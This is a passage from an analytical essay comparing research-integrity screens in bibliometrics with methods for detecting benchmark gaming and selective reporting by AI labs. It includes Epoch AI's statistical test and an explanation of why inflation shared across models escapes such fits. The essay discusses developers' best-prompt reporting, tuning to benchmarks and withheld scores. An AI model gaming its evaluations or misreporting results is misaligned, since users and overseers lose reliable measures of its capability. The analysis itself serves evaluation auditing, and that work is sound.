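In an invented example, a university has 1,000 eligible authors, of whom 200 are top-cited, so its score starts at 20%. The expected number of people over each limit is 5% of the 200, or ten. If 16 exceed the self-citation limit, the formula subtracts six from the 200. If only six exceed the limit for discontinued journals, it adds four back. It subtracts another 15 for 30 retraction authorships. The total penalty is 17, and the final score is 183/1,000, or 18.3%.

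Ioannidis and colleagues call the weights largely arbitrary. They tried the 80th and 99th percentiles instead, and halved and doubled the retraction penalty. The overall ranking barely changed, but some institutions rose or fell many places. The retraction penalty is not adjusted for field, although retraction rates differ between disciplines.

Institutions' penalties for the three warning signs were only weakly correlated: −0.05 between retractions and self-citation, 0.12 between self-citation and discontinued journals, and 0.22 between retractions and discontinued journals. A low self-citation rate is therefore almost no guide to an institution's retractions. If all three signs reflected a general lack of integrity, the penalties would tend to rise together, so the combined score should not be read as a measure of one underlying trait.

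The penalties also cluster by country. Russia has 26 of the 100 institutions with the largest self-citation penalties relative to their number of top-cited authors, and China has 75 of the 100 with the largest retraction penalties. Ioannidis and colleagues caution that the mix of disciplines, rapid growth in publishing and gaps in the database could all contribute. They call the three indicators "warning signals rather than validated proof" of integrity failures.

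### Why Alphabet and Microsoft gained

Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from 37.29% to 40.20% after the corrections. That moved it from fourth place to first, ahead of Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Princeton. Microsoft rose from 30.20% to 32.61%.

They gained because the formula gives a bonus to any institution where fewer than 5% of top-cited authors exceed a limit. An institution with no one above either limit and no retractions would get the maximum bonus, a tenth of its original figure. Alphabet's figure rose by 7.8% and Microsoft's by 8.0%. For rises of this size, *R*/2, *S* and *D* together come to only about two for every 100 top-cited authors at each company, so at most about 2% of those authors had a high self-citation rate, compared with an expected 5%. The bonus is not limited to technology companies. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, rose from 33.98%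 to 36.41%.

The formula doesn't use the companies' benchmark scores, so these figures aren't evidence about them. The figures also partly reflect work done elsewhere, because Scopus assigns authors to the affiliation on their latest papers, while the citation data cover their whole careers. If a professor joins Alphabet after decades at a university, the university work counts in Alphabet's figures.

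The ranking also leaves out smaller research groups. Meta's FAIR laboratory had too few eligible authors to be ranked, though 69.23% of them were top-cited. The publisher Wolters Kluwer had the highest share of all, with 19 top-cited authors out of 24 (79%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 90%).

### What a percentile limit leaves out

A 95th-percentile limit flags about 5% of the reference group no matter how its members behave. Suppose a subfield has 1,000 top-cited authors, all honest, with self-citation rates spread evenly between zero and 30%. The limit would be 28.5%, and the screen would flag 50 honest authors.

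Now suppose that 600 of them, chosen at random, start gaming and each raise their rates by 20 percentage points. The limit rises to 47.5%, and the screen again flags 50 people. This time all 50 are gaming, but the screen misses the other 550. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how common gaming is.

A fixed limit of 30% would do better in this example, producing no flags in the first case and 400 correct flags in the second. But to choose 30%, the analyst would need to know how honest authors behave, either from an earlier period or from a group with no reason to game the metric.

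A percentile rule can still show where high rates are concentrated. If 20% of one university's top-cited authors exceed a limit that only 5% of their peers exceed, the difference needs an explanation. But the ranking's self-citation bonuses and penalties roughly cancel out across all top-cited authors, so an institution can earn a bonus because self-citation rates have risen elsewhere.

### Applying the rule to launch scores

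The direct equivalent for AI would be a lab's self-reported share, the proportion of its models' published scores that the lab produced. In launch posts, this share is often close to 100%. If ten labs publish only their own results at launch, each has a share of 100%, whether it tests carefully or invents its numbers. The 95th percentile is then also 100%, so no lab can exceed it.

A high share can have innocent causes. Before release, outsiders usually cannot test a model unless its developer lets them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The share should fall after release as other people publish results, much as a scientist's self-citation rate tends to be highest early in a career. A fair comparison would therefore use models of the same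 age.

A lab could also lower its share of self-reported scores by paying a contractor to run the tests, without making the scores more reliable. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes between in-house, contracted and independent evaluation. A screen with only the categories "self" and "other" would count the contractor as an outsider, even if the lab had chosen the settings.

The Italian design might be more useful, because it needs a change in incentives rather than a normal level. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risks, so it could provide a date when incentives changed. But a developer wanting to avoid extra regulation would have a reason to score low. The law also covers every major lab that sells in Europe, which leaves no obvious equivalent of the ten countries Baccini and colleagues used for comparison.

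### Counts of who ran the tests

Collections that go beyond launch posts show more variation. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the *Evaluation Cards* database of Reuel and colleagues has 213 results from 19 organisations, and OpenAI produced 27 of them, or 13%. A reader who distrusts those 27 can exclude them and still have 186, just as self-citations can be excluded from a researcher's citation count. But the remaining results may not cover the same tests. For FrontierMath and HumanEval, an older coding test, the only GPT-5 scores in the database are OpenAI's own. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself, so the database may be missing an independent score for that test.

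On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 383 of 401 models have only third-party results, 12 have both third-party and developer-reported results, and six have only developer-reported results. A screen could flag those six as unusual on this benchmark. They might be new or hard to access, which an analyst could check quickly.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined evaluations of social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact in 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely third-party, 17 were entirely from developers, and 20 mixed the two. Entirely third-party sources therefore make up 85% of the later sources, but only 49% of all 434 when release reports are included. Neither figure covers capability scores. Only the developer can reliably report some facts, such as where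 the training data came from, so a self-reported share of 100% is unavoidable on those topics.

### Public registers

A screen would be easier to run if every result came with a record of who produced it. *Every Eval Ever*, the public register described by Batzner and colleagues, has a field where contributors mark each result as first-party, third-party or their own. By May 2026 the register held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record and must file a separate correction, which would prevent unannounced changes like those on OpenAI's launch page for Astra.

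Contribution to the register is voluntary, however. About 71% of the entries come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and Google DeepMind supplied 108 entries, or 0.05%. The 27 source organisations do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although other contributors may have copied their scores. It is therefore often clearer from the register who supplied a record than who ran the test.

*Evaluation Cards* draws on this register, and Reuel and colleagues list as one of its limitations that the evaluator's relationship to the developer is self-reported. Their software correctly matched 77.4% of a sample of 200 benchmark names. If it treats two names for one test as separate tests, results from two parties are counted as two cases with one reporter each. Their figure of 98.2% for model–benchmark pairs with only one reporting party may therefore be somewhat too high.

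Developers' entries also include less detail. For 180 pairs with both kinds of result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while third-party records contained 16.6% of them on average. This may be partly because test software can export its settings automatically, while tables in launch posts usually omit them.

A complete register of published scores would still miss a lab's unpublished runs. Suppose two labs each run 20 tests on their own model, and each model also has 20 independent results. One lab publishes only its best score, so the self-reported share of its model's published scores is 1/21, or about 5%. The other lab publishes all 20 of its scores, so its share is 50%. A screen based on that share would flag the more open lab.

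## Screens for sudden changes in authorship roles

A university can raise its publication count by adding its name to papers that other people led. It might pay productive researchers elsewhere to list it as a second affiliation, or its own staff might accept or buy authorship on papers they did little to produce. A single case is hard to spot, but hundreds change the mix of authorship roles held by people affiliated with the university.

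According to Chemistry World, first authors do most of the work on a study, including its design, data collection and analysis. The corresponding author deals with the journal and answers questions about the paper. A university's first-authorship rate is the share of its papers whose first author is affiliated with it. Someone who has bought or been given a place on the author list usually appears below the first author, so the university's paper count rises while its first-authorship rate falls.

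The signal is rough. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) note in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* that co-authored papers obscure who did what, and that only some journals publish contribution statements, which are self-reported. Mathematicians and economists often list authors alphabetically rather than by contribution.

### Fourteen universities

Meho and Akl (2025), in *Using bibliometrics to detect questionable authorship and affiliation practices*, started with 80 universities that publish heavily and whose output had more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, while the global average rose by 20%. At 14 of them, the first-authorship rate had fallen by more than 15 percentage points, compared with an average fall of 3 points. Six of the 14 are public universities in Saudi Arabia, and the others are private institutions in India, Egypt, Iraq and Lebanon.

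Together, the 14 universities published 234% more papers in 2023 than in 2019, and their first-authorship rate fell by 23 percentage points. The number of their researchers who published 40 or more articles in a year rose from 23 to 177. Output grew by 1% to 6% at the universities Meho and Akl used for comparison, which were Caltech, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley.

One person can account for much of such a change. *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices* (Meho and Akl, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes an engineering academic who averaged one article a year until 2021, then published 231 in 2022 and 516 in 2023. The 516 articles made up 38% of the university's output that year. The academic was first author of three of the 747 articles from those two years.

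The data on second affiliations are mixed on whether bought affiliations explain the whole group. Among the 16 universities in the 2024 version, the share of papers whose authors listed several affiliations was 18% in both 2019 and 2023. The share rose from 15% to 76% at the Lebanese American University but fell from 43% to 9% at Taif University in Saudi Arabia.

None of the 14 universities answered Retraction Watch's request for comment, and Chandigarh University did not respond to Chemistry World either. Samer Saab, an engineer at the Lebanese American University, objected in *Questionable Authorship Practices or Questionable Methodology?* (2025) that the thresholds are arbitrary, the control group is questionable and the study ignores legitimate explanations. His university is one of those flagged, so his opinion is not neutral. But Meho and Akl work at the American University of Beirut,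 which they disclosed in the preprint is a peer of one of the flagged universities.

### Ninety-eight fast growers

Meho (2025), in *Gaming the Metrics?*, ran a similar screen on the 1,000 universities with the most publications, comparing 2018–2019 with 2023–2024. Output had grown by more than 140% at 98 of them. From these, Meho selected 16 where the first-authorship rate had fallen by more than 35% and the corresponding-authorship rate by more than 15%, then added two from a parallel search in InCites, Clarivate's analysis tool.

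These limits are relative and easy to confuse with the percentage points in the other study. If one university's rate falls from 60% to 39% and another's falls from 40% to 26%, both rates have fallen by 35%, but the first fell by 21 percentage points and the second by 14.

The 82 fast growers that Meho did not select are a better comparison group than MIT or Princeton. Their first-authorship rate fell by only 2% on average, and their corresponding-authorship rate rose by 8%. These averages leave out the worst cases, but even if the first-authorship rate at the other 16 fell by about 44%, the average reported for the final group, the mean fall for all 98 would be only about 9%. Universities that grow rapidly do not usually lose their leading authorship roles. Unfortunately, the study's comparisons of citations, retractions and prolific authors use top-ranked universities instead of these 82.

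The selection also depends on the database. Meho chose most of the universities with SciVal, Elsevier's analysis tool, but reported their authorship rates from InCites, where five of the 18 do not meet the 35% limit. The rate at the University of Ha'il fell from 53% to 50%. At Najran University, apparently one of the two that Meho added from InCites, it rose from 44% to 45%.

Meho also found signs of a citation ring. On average, each of the 18 universities had 17 institutions that supplied at least 1% of the citations to its most-cited papers, and 9.5 of those institutions were in the group. Unlike CIDRE, Meho's analysis has no null model to estimate how many citations such universities would normally exchange. The universities also share authors. Of 425 researchers who began publishing under the group's names in 2023 and soon had more than ten papers there, 159 listed two or more of the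 group's universities at once. When one of these researchers cites their own work, the database can record the self-citation as one university citing another.

The number of researchers with 40 or more articles in a year rose from 29 to 392 across the group, while it roughly doubled in the rest of the world. This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because people who put their names on dozens of papers can rarely be first author of most of them, so an influx of them would lower the first-authorship rate by itself.

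Retractions are better evidence, since Meho did not use them to select the universities and journals decide what to retract. The group included 15 of the 50 universities with the world's highest retraction rates for papers from 2022 and 2023, up from one for papers from 2018 and 2019.

### The Research Integrity Risk Index

Meho turned two of these warning signs into the Research Integrity Risk Index, or RI². In the original edition of June 2025, the score was

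RI² = (*R*/26.82 + *D*/15.35) / 2,

where *R* is the number of retractions per 1,000 articles and *D* is the percentage of articles in journals that Scopus or Web of Science has removed for poor standards. The divisors are the highest values among the 1,000 universities. An invented university with six retractions per 1,000 articles and 3% of its articles in removed journals would score 0.21. That puts it in the "High Risk" tier, which runs from 0.174 to 0.252. Scores above that range earn a "Red Flag", which marks the top 5% of the 1,000.

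The weight of each sign depends on the worst university's value for that sign, although the formula appears to weight both equally. If the highest retraction rate had been twice as large, each retraction would have counted half as much. The index does not use authorship roles. It rated 17 of the 18 universities Red Flag and the other High Risk, but this is not an independent test because Meho designed the index after seeing how unusual the group was.

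Kochetkov's published review, *PREreview of Gaming the Metrics?*, assesses the screen and the index separately. Kochetkov called the method for finding unusual universities rigorous, but found the selection steps hard to follow and noted that the meaning of first and corresponding authorship varies between countries and institutions. Kochetkov thought the index was a mistake because nothing justifies its equal weights, and because reducing a complex institution to one number repeats the main fault of the university rankings that Meho criticises. Kochetkov recommended reporting the components separately and checking how strongly they correlate.

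American University of Beirut's *RI²* page describes a later edition of the index that reports these correlations. This edition adds institutional self-citation as a third component, limits the effect of extreme values and compares universities within three broad categories. Among science and engineering universities, the correlation between retractions and removed journals is 0.80. Because the three components have equal weights, two-thirds of the score comes from measures that largely overlap. The page defends equal weights because no good evidence supports any others, and says that the index is not an allegation of misconduct.

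*From Risk to Resilience* (Meho, 2025) describes a planned fourth component that will cover authorship roles by counting first and corresponding authors on retracted papers per 1,000 articles. This is a reasonable measure of responsibility, but a university that had bought places in the middle of author lists would score well on it.

The tiers' cautious wording may have little effect on how the public reacts to them. According to one headline in *In the Media*, the American University of Beirut's list of press coverage, Iraq's higher education ministry dismissed the index as unrecognised after it cast doubt on research at eight Iraqi universities.

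### How much the choice of limits matters

The 2024 preprint used different cutoffs from the published study. It began with 50 universities that had grown by more than 130%, then kept the 16 that were among the world's top 20 for falls in first authorship or for increases in international collaboration. The published version dropped three and added the Saveetha Institute in India. Two of the three had lost 14 points of first authorship in the preprint's data, just under the published study's cutoff of 15. Saveetha's output grew by 99.5% by the counts Retraction Watch printed, slightly less than the required doubling.

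Across the preprint, the published study and Meho's larger study, 21 universities appear at least once. Ten appear in all three, so their inclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary limit. Whether the other 11 appear depends at least partly on the analyst's choice of limits, years and databases.

The screen selected universities for a large fall in first authorship, so the selected group was certain to show one. The 23-point drop therefore does not confirm that the screen selected the right universities.

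The slow-growing controls add little, because they can't show what honest growth looks like. Their main use is to show why a low first-authorship rate alone is no warning sign. In 2023, Caltech researchers were first authors on 37% of its papers, which placed it 965th among the 1,000 universities. Rates also vary by subject, and that year's averages ranged from 42% in clinical medicine to between 52% and 56% in computer science, engineering and mathematics. A university could therefore see its rate fall because it opened a large hospital. This does not explain the rates at Meho's 18 universities, whose growth was mostly in science and engineering.

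### An honest university that the screen would flag

Suppose a university publishes 1,000 papers a year, and its own people are first authors on 60% of them. It then joins several international projects. Four years later it still produces the original 1,000 papers at the same rate, plus 1,000 collaborative papers on which its people are first authors 25% of the time. Its new rate is

(600 + 250) / 2,000 = 42.5%.

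The rate has fallen by 17.5 points, more than the limit of 15, and one more paper would take the institution's growth in output past 100%. The screen would then flag the institution, even though its researchers now lead 850 papers instead of 600. Meho told Chemistry World that a decline is natural when output rises significantly, but found the scale of the decline surprising.

One way to take account of scale is to estimate the first-authorship rate on the added papers alone. Multiplying the preprint's paper counts by its first-authorship rates gives a rough number of papers that each university led in 2019 and in 2023. The increase in that number, divided by the increase in all papers, gives the rate for the growth:

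| University | All papers, 2019 → 2023 | First-authorship rate | Papers led | Rate on added papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future University in Egypt | 127 → 1,373 | 44% → 10% | 56 → 137 | 7% |
| King Khalid University | 1,327 → 5,158 | 48% → 18% | 637 → 928 | 8% |
| Lebanese American University | 315 → 2,637 | 55% → 17% | 173 → 448 | 12% |
| University of Petroleum and Energy Studies | 308 → 1,569 | 60% → 32% | 185 → 502 | 25% |
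| Lovely Professional University | 838 → 2,302 | 65% → 50% | 545 → 1,151 | 41% |

The counts and the rates come from different databases, so only large differences are meaningful. Lovely Professional University led about 41% of its added papers, a higher rate than Caltech's. The University of Petroleum and Energy Studies matches the hypothetical honest case. Although all five universities look alike in a list of flags, outsiders led around nine in ten of the added papers at the first three, which is much harder to explain by ordinary collaboration.

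A university's output after exposure can also help show how it had grown. Ton Duc Thang University in Vietnam published 302 articles in 2016 and 3,339 in 2020. After public scrutiny of its practice of giving foreign researchers secondary affiliations, its output fell to 755 in 2022 and 554 in 2023. A university that had grown by hiring staff and building laboratories would be unlikely to lose more than three-quarters of its output in two years.

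### Author lists in AI technical reports

The screen fails when applied to AI labs. A lab's technical report normally lists its own staff as authors, so the lab's first-authorship rate is 100% no matter who ran the benchmarks. The order of names also reveals little.

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists 3,295 authors. The first letters of the first 43 given names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so their order does not rank contributions. Google's report on the original Gemini models grouped authors by role, such as lead and core contributor, and stated that the order within each role was random.

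Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists more than 500 authors alphabetically by first name. It separates core contributors, who worked on the models for at least two-thirds of the project, from people who worked on them for at least a fifth of it. After a revision, Aaron Grattafiori, whose first name comes earlier in the alphabet, replaced Abhimanyu Dubey as first author. A screen could wrongly flag this as a change of leadership.

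DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 names, alphabetized by first name within three groups: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. None of these groups identifies who ran the benchmarks.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists the company as its author and is the most informative of the four. The evaluation section of its contribution statement names the people who led the benchmark runs and those who investigated contamination, in alphabetical order within each list. But the statement credits people by area of work, not by individual test, so a reader cannot look up who scored a particular benchmark.

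The number of authors on a paper is no more useful than their order. Siano, Segreti and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative Authorship Index*, look for padded author lists by comparing the number of authors on a paper with the numbers on the papers it cites. The Gemini 2.5 report would almost certainly stand out, but only because Google credits thousands of employees. Meho's studies would omit that report. *Gaming the Metrics?* excludes papers with more than 100 co-authors, which removes the Gemini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek reports.

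### A role record for each test

A more useful record would list organisations instead of individuals, showing for each benchmark who built the test, ran it, scored the answers and paid for it. It would also give the versions of the test and the harness, since a change in either can move a score by many points. The closest equivalent to a first-authorship rate would then be the share of a lab's reported tests that outsiders ran.

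In an invented example, a lab reports 10 benchmarks for its spring model, six of them run by outsiders. For its autumn model it reports 12, three of them run by outsiders. The share run by outsiders has fallen from 60% to 25%, so the lab appears to be relying less on independent testing.

Most of the fall comes from changes to the list. The lab dropped two externally run tests because almost every model now gets full marks on them. It also added four tests of long office tasks, which it ran itself because no outside group yet offered anything similar. These changes alone would have reduced the share to 4/12, or 33%. The remaining eight points come from one coding test that an outside evaluator ran in spring and the lab ran in autumn.

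The full record for that coding test shows several other changes:

| | Spring model | Autumn model | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by | University group; 500 tasks | Same group; 450 tasks | The builders removed 50 broken tasks |
| Run by | Outside evaluator | The lab | The evaluator could not get access before launch |
| Harness | Evaluator's standard software | The lab's own agent software | Customers will use the model with that software |
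| Scored by | Automatic tests | Automatic tests and an AI judge | The automatic tests had rejected some correct answers |
| Paid by | Public grant | The lab | The grant ended and longer runs cost more |
| Score | 61% | 78% | The new model is better |

Removing the broken tasks could explain some of the 17-point rise in the score. The spring model solved 305 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 50 of the broken ones, it would have scored 305/450, or about 68%, on the revised test. If the spring model were rerun under all the autumn conditions and scored 72%, then 11 of the 17 points would have come from the changed conditions and six from the better model.

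A lab could have changed the runner and harness by itself. The change of payer involves a second organisation, because the university group now depends on the lab for money it used to get from a public grant. If the lab was already paying when the group chose which 50 tasks to remove, an investigator would want to see the list and find out who proposed it. If the group published the list before the grant ended, the payment could hardly have influenced it.

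## The honest baseline when labs test themselves

An analyst could use a record of who built, ran and paid for each test to decide which scores deserve a closer look. A screen also needs an estimate of the scores that honest labs would report. Bibliometric screens get the equivalent estimate from ordinary journals and authors. That works when most of the parties are honest, many of them are comparable, their normal behaviour changes slowly, and outsiders keep a nearly complete record and can see the quantity being gamed without relying on its producer's account.

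### Five assumptions

Few journals are known offenders. Kojaku and colleagues count 227 journals that Journal Citation Reports suspended between 2007 and 2019, while their network contains 48,821. Even if ten times as many had cheated, more than 95% of the network would have been honest.

Questionable reporting may be the norm among AI developers. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The researchers ran these models with a range of plausible prompts and compared the results with the scores that developers had reported on a standard set of tests. Most of the reported scores were above the median for the range. A developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development, without breaking a rule or intending to mislead. But if most developers do this, a baseline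 estimated from their scores is already inflated, and a developer that reported its score from a typical prompt would look unusually weak.

There are also too few leading labs for their differences to average out, and published comparisons between them often mix scores measured under different setups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight used scores from rerunning the compared models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from elsewhere.

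Journals' citation habits change slowly enough for CIDRE to use one set of research fields for 20 years of data. AI progress is much less steady. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year on its capability scale before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. A lab whose scores suddenly jump may have found a better training method, as several did when they introduced reasoning models. Real changes of pace are also hard to identify. When the researchers tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

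A blank between two journals in a citation index usually means that one did not cite the other, but a blank in a table of AI scores may mean that a lab withheld a result it disliked. *A Rosetta Stone* excluded every model with three or fewer scores, and its 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks still fill only 19% of the table.

The fifth assumption fails most clearly, because a self-reported score comes from a run that outsiders did not see. Only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation.

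Outsiders can sometimes rerun a lab's test, as Epoch AI did with GPQA. Its comparison covers eight models, but Mistral's figure came from a third party, so labs reported only seven of the scores themselves. Six of those were higher than Epoch's and one was 0.2 points lower; on average, the seven were 1.1 points higher. If labs' scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small advantage shared by most labs, and ordinary differences in setup could explain it. No single lab stood out, but a score would have had to exceed Epoch's by roughly four to six points to do so.

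### Epoch AI's test for gaming

The closest anyone has come to testing leading labs for gaming as a group is an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone*. The study predicts every score from the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%.

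The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore anchor the scale to one benchmark by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

To test for gaming, they called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They then estimated capabilities separately from the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks that covered the most models. Tuning or selective reporting should raise the estimates from the reported group.

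Fitting the two groups separately would produce unrelated scales, so the researchers put the same anchor benchmark in both. They repeated the comparison with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. The paper refers to 20 anchors, although the groups of nine and ten benchmarks total 19. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether chance could produce such a gap. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two groups 100 times and measured the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant for any anchor.

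### How large the gap is

*A Rosetta Stone* equates 0.12 units with a sixth of a year of progress, or two months. At the study's main estimate of 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is 0.12/0.55 = 0.22 years, or about 2.6 months. The faster rate it found after April 2024, 0.689 units a year, gives 2.1 months. The researchers may have used that rate, but they do not say so.

Either way, the gap is large enough to matter when models are closely matched. For example, the study's estimates for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are only 0.14 units apart.

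A non-significant result would be good evidence of honesty only if the test would probably have detected dishonesty. If chance gaps are roughly normally distributed and the p-value is 0.22, the gap would have had to reach about 0.19 units to be significant in a two-sided test, or 0.26 in a one-sided test. That is four to six months of progress, and a real gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time. The 20 p-values do not add up to stronger evidence in either direction, because they come from overlapping data. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes about audits of coding benchmarks, a small gap with a wide confidence interval means the audit could not establish much.

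The choice of data also affects the test. The cut-off of 2024 excludes MMLU, GPQA and the school mathematics test GSM8K, which labs had used in their publicity for longest. The researchers also left out most systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified, which is sensible for measuring general capability but removes some of the most likely cases of gaming. Epoch ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, so labs could not have inflated those scores by choosing a favourable harness. "Unreported" means only that the researchers found no published score from the eight developers, so a lab may still have trained for the test.

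When a model had scores from several evaluation settings, the researchers used the highest, which could have created a gap without any gaming. Popular benchmarks probably have more settings to choose from, so this selection alone would raise scores on them.

Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers whose reporting defined the groups, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah. The paper discloses the funding on its first page, and the code is public. Nothing suggests that the funding changed the result, but a test of whether labs game benchmarks would be more convincing if none of the labs had paid for it.

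### Inflation that the formula absorbs

The formula also has a blind spot that more data would not remove. If gaming adds g units to model m's apparent capability on benchmark b, the model's score becomes σ(α_b(C_m + g − D_b)).

If every model gains the same g on that benchmark, the expression inside the brackets equals C_m − (D_b − g). The fit is as good as before, and the benchmark just looks g units easier. If one model gains g on every benchmark, the fit is also unchanged, and the model looks g units more capable. Only an uneven gain leaves residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The slope can absorb some uneven gains too. If stronger models gain proportionally more on one benchmark, that benchmark just appears to have a steeper slope.

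In an invented example, model A has a capability of 0 and model B a capability of 1. Benchmark X has a difficulty of 0 and benchmark Y a difficulty of 1, with both slopes fixed at 1. Each gain is one unit.

| | A on X | A on Y | B on X | B on Y | Conclusion from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% | Correct |
| Both models gain on Y | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% | Y is as easy as X |
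| A gains on both benchmarks | 73% | 50% | 73% | 50% | A is as capable as B |
| A gains on Y only | 50% | 50% | 73% | 50% | No exact fit |

In the last row, the closest fit on the log-odds scale (where the formula is a straight line) predicts that A scores 56% on X and 44% on Y, and that B scores 68% on X and 56% on Y. On Y, model A now scores six points more than predicted. But model B, which is honest, scores five points more than predicted on X, and the table doesn't show which of the two gamed a benchmark.

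More models and benchmarks make a lone cheat easier to identify, provided that it is alone. Suppose that eight equally sized labs each have one model, all eight models take the same ten benchmarks, and some of the labs inflate one benchmark by one unit. On that benchmark, the residuals in capability units are:

| Labs that inflate | Residual for each inflating lab | Residual for each honest lab |
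|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.79 | −0.11 |
| 4 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 7 | +0.11 | −0.79 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When seven labs inflate their benchmark results, the honest lab is the outlier. A percentile rule has a similar weakness because its limit rises as more people game the measure.

Epoch's comparison of two groups still has this problem because both groups include the same anchor. If every model gains equally on the reported benchmarks, those benchmarks look easier relative to an uninflated anchor, and estimated capabilities stay the same. If the anchor is inflated, capabilities rise equally in both fits, and the difference between them is still zero.

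Uneven gains can also cancel, because the test averages over models. In the earlier example, only A gains on Y. Suppose we add an honest benchmark Z that is as difficult as Y originally was. With X as the anchor, a fit to X and Y gives capabilities of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, while a fit to X and Z gives the correct 0 and 1. The inflated group raises A by 0.25 and lowers B by 0.25, so the average gap is zero. In a complete table, the average gap is always zero on the log-odds scale, because the anchor fixes the average capability in both fits.

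The cancellation is not exact because the real table has many blanks and the study fits percentages instead of log-odds, so a gap such as 0.12 can appear. But the size of the gap does not reliably show how much gaming there was. Separate gaps for each lab would be more informative than the average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that inflation from contamination is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, so an average correction would erase the difference an audit is meant to detect.

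A benchmark's makers can reduce the blind spot by establishing its difficulty before anyone can train on it. *GIM* (2026), which tests combinations of several kinds of reasoning, has 615 public questions and 205 private ones, and it estimated each model's ability separately from the two sets. Across 47 model configurations, the two estimates differed by a median of about 0.13 on the log-odds scale, or roughly three percentage points for a model that scores 50%. No model had a systematic advantage on the public questions.

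The makers estimated the difficulty of all 820 questions together, from the same models' answers. If every model had shared an advantage on the public questions, those questions would have been rated easier, which would have hidden the advantage. Such a shared advantage is unlikely on a new benchmark. The makers plan to keep the estimated difficulties fixed for future models, so a later gain on the public questions would show up even if every lab shared it.

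### Real strengths leave residuals too

A screen can detect a gain that is uneven across benchmarks, but the gain may be honest. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on coding and Google on multimodal tasks. A screen that flagged large residuals would flag both companies, even if the residuals only reflected these different priorities.

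Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation between models. The first combination gave similar positive weights to most benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second was of borderline statistical significance, and models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second combination were all versions of Claude.

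Claude's pattern looks more like a general skill at agentic work than tuning to particular benchmarks. The four benchmarks with large positive weights in the second combination were The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment. Of these, *A Rosetta Stone* counts only OSWorld as a benchmark that labs report, so Anthropic would have had little to gain from tuning Claude to the other three. A residual on one famous benchmark, with no matching advantage on similar but obscure ones, would be more suspicious.

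Results for individual questions could help where averages cannot, as with the mistakes in FrontierMath's answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking for overlap with benchmark data when a model's answers often match official answers that differ from those of stronger, independent models.

The broad first combination is harder to interpret. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. This may be because models have a single underlying ability that helps with everything, or because developers work separately on each skill customers want and improve them all at once. *Benchmark Scores* acknowledges the two would look nearly the same in the data. In the second case, preparation for many kinds of test would raise C_m, and the formula would count that preparation as general capability.

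### Preparing for the kind of test

Such preparation doesn't have to involve any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to choose training data. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions because MMLU uses that format. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues write that this practice "is not a malpractice".

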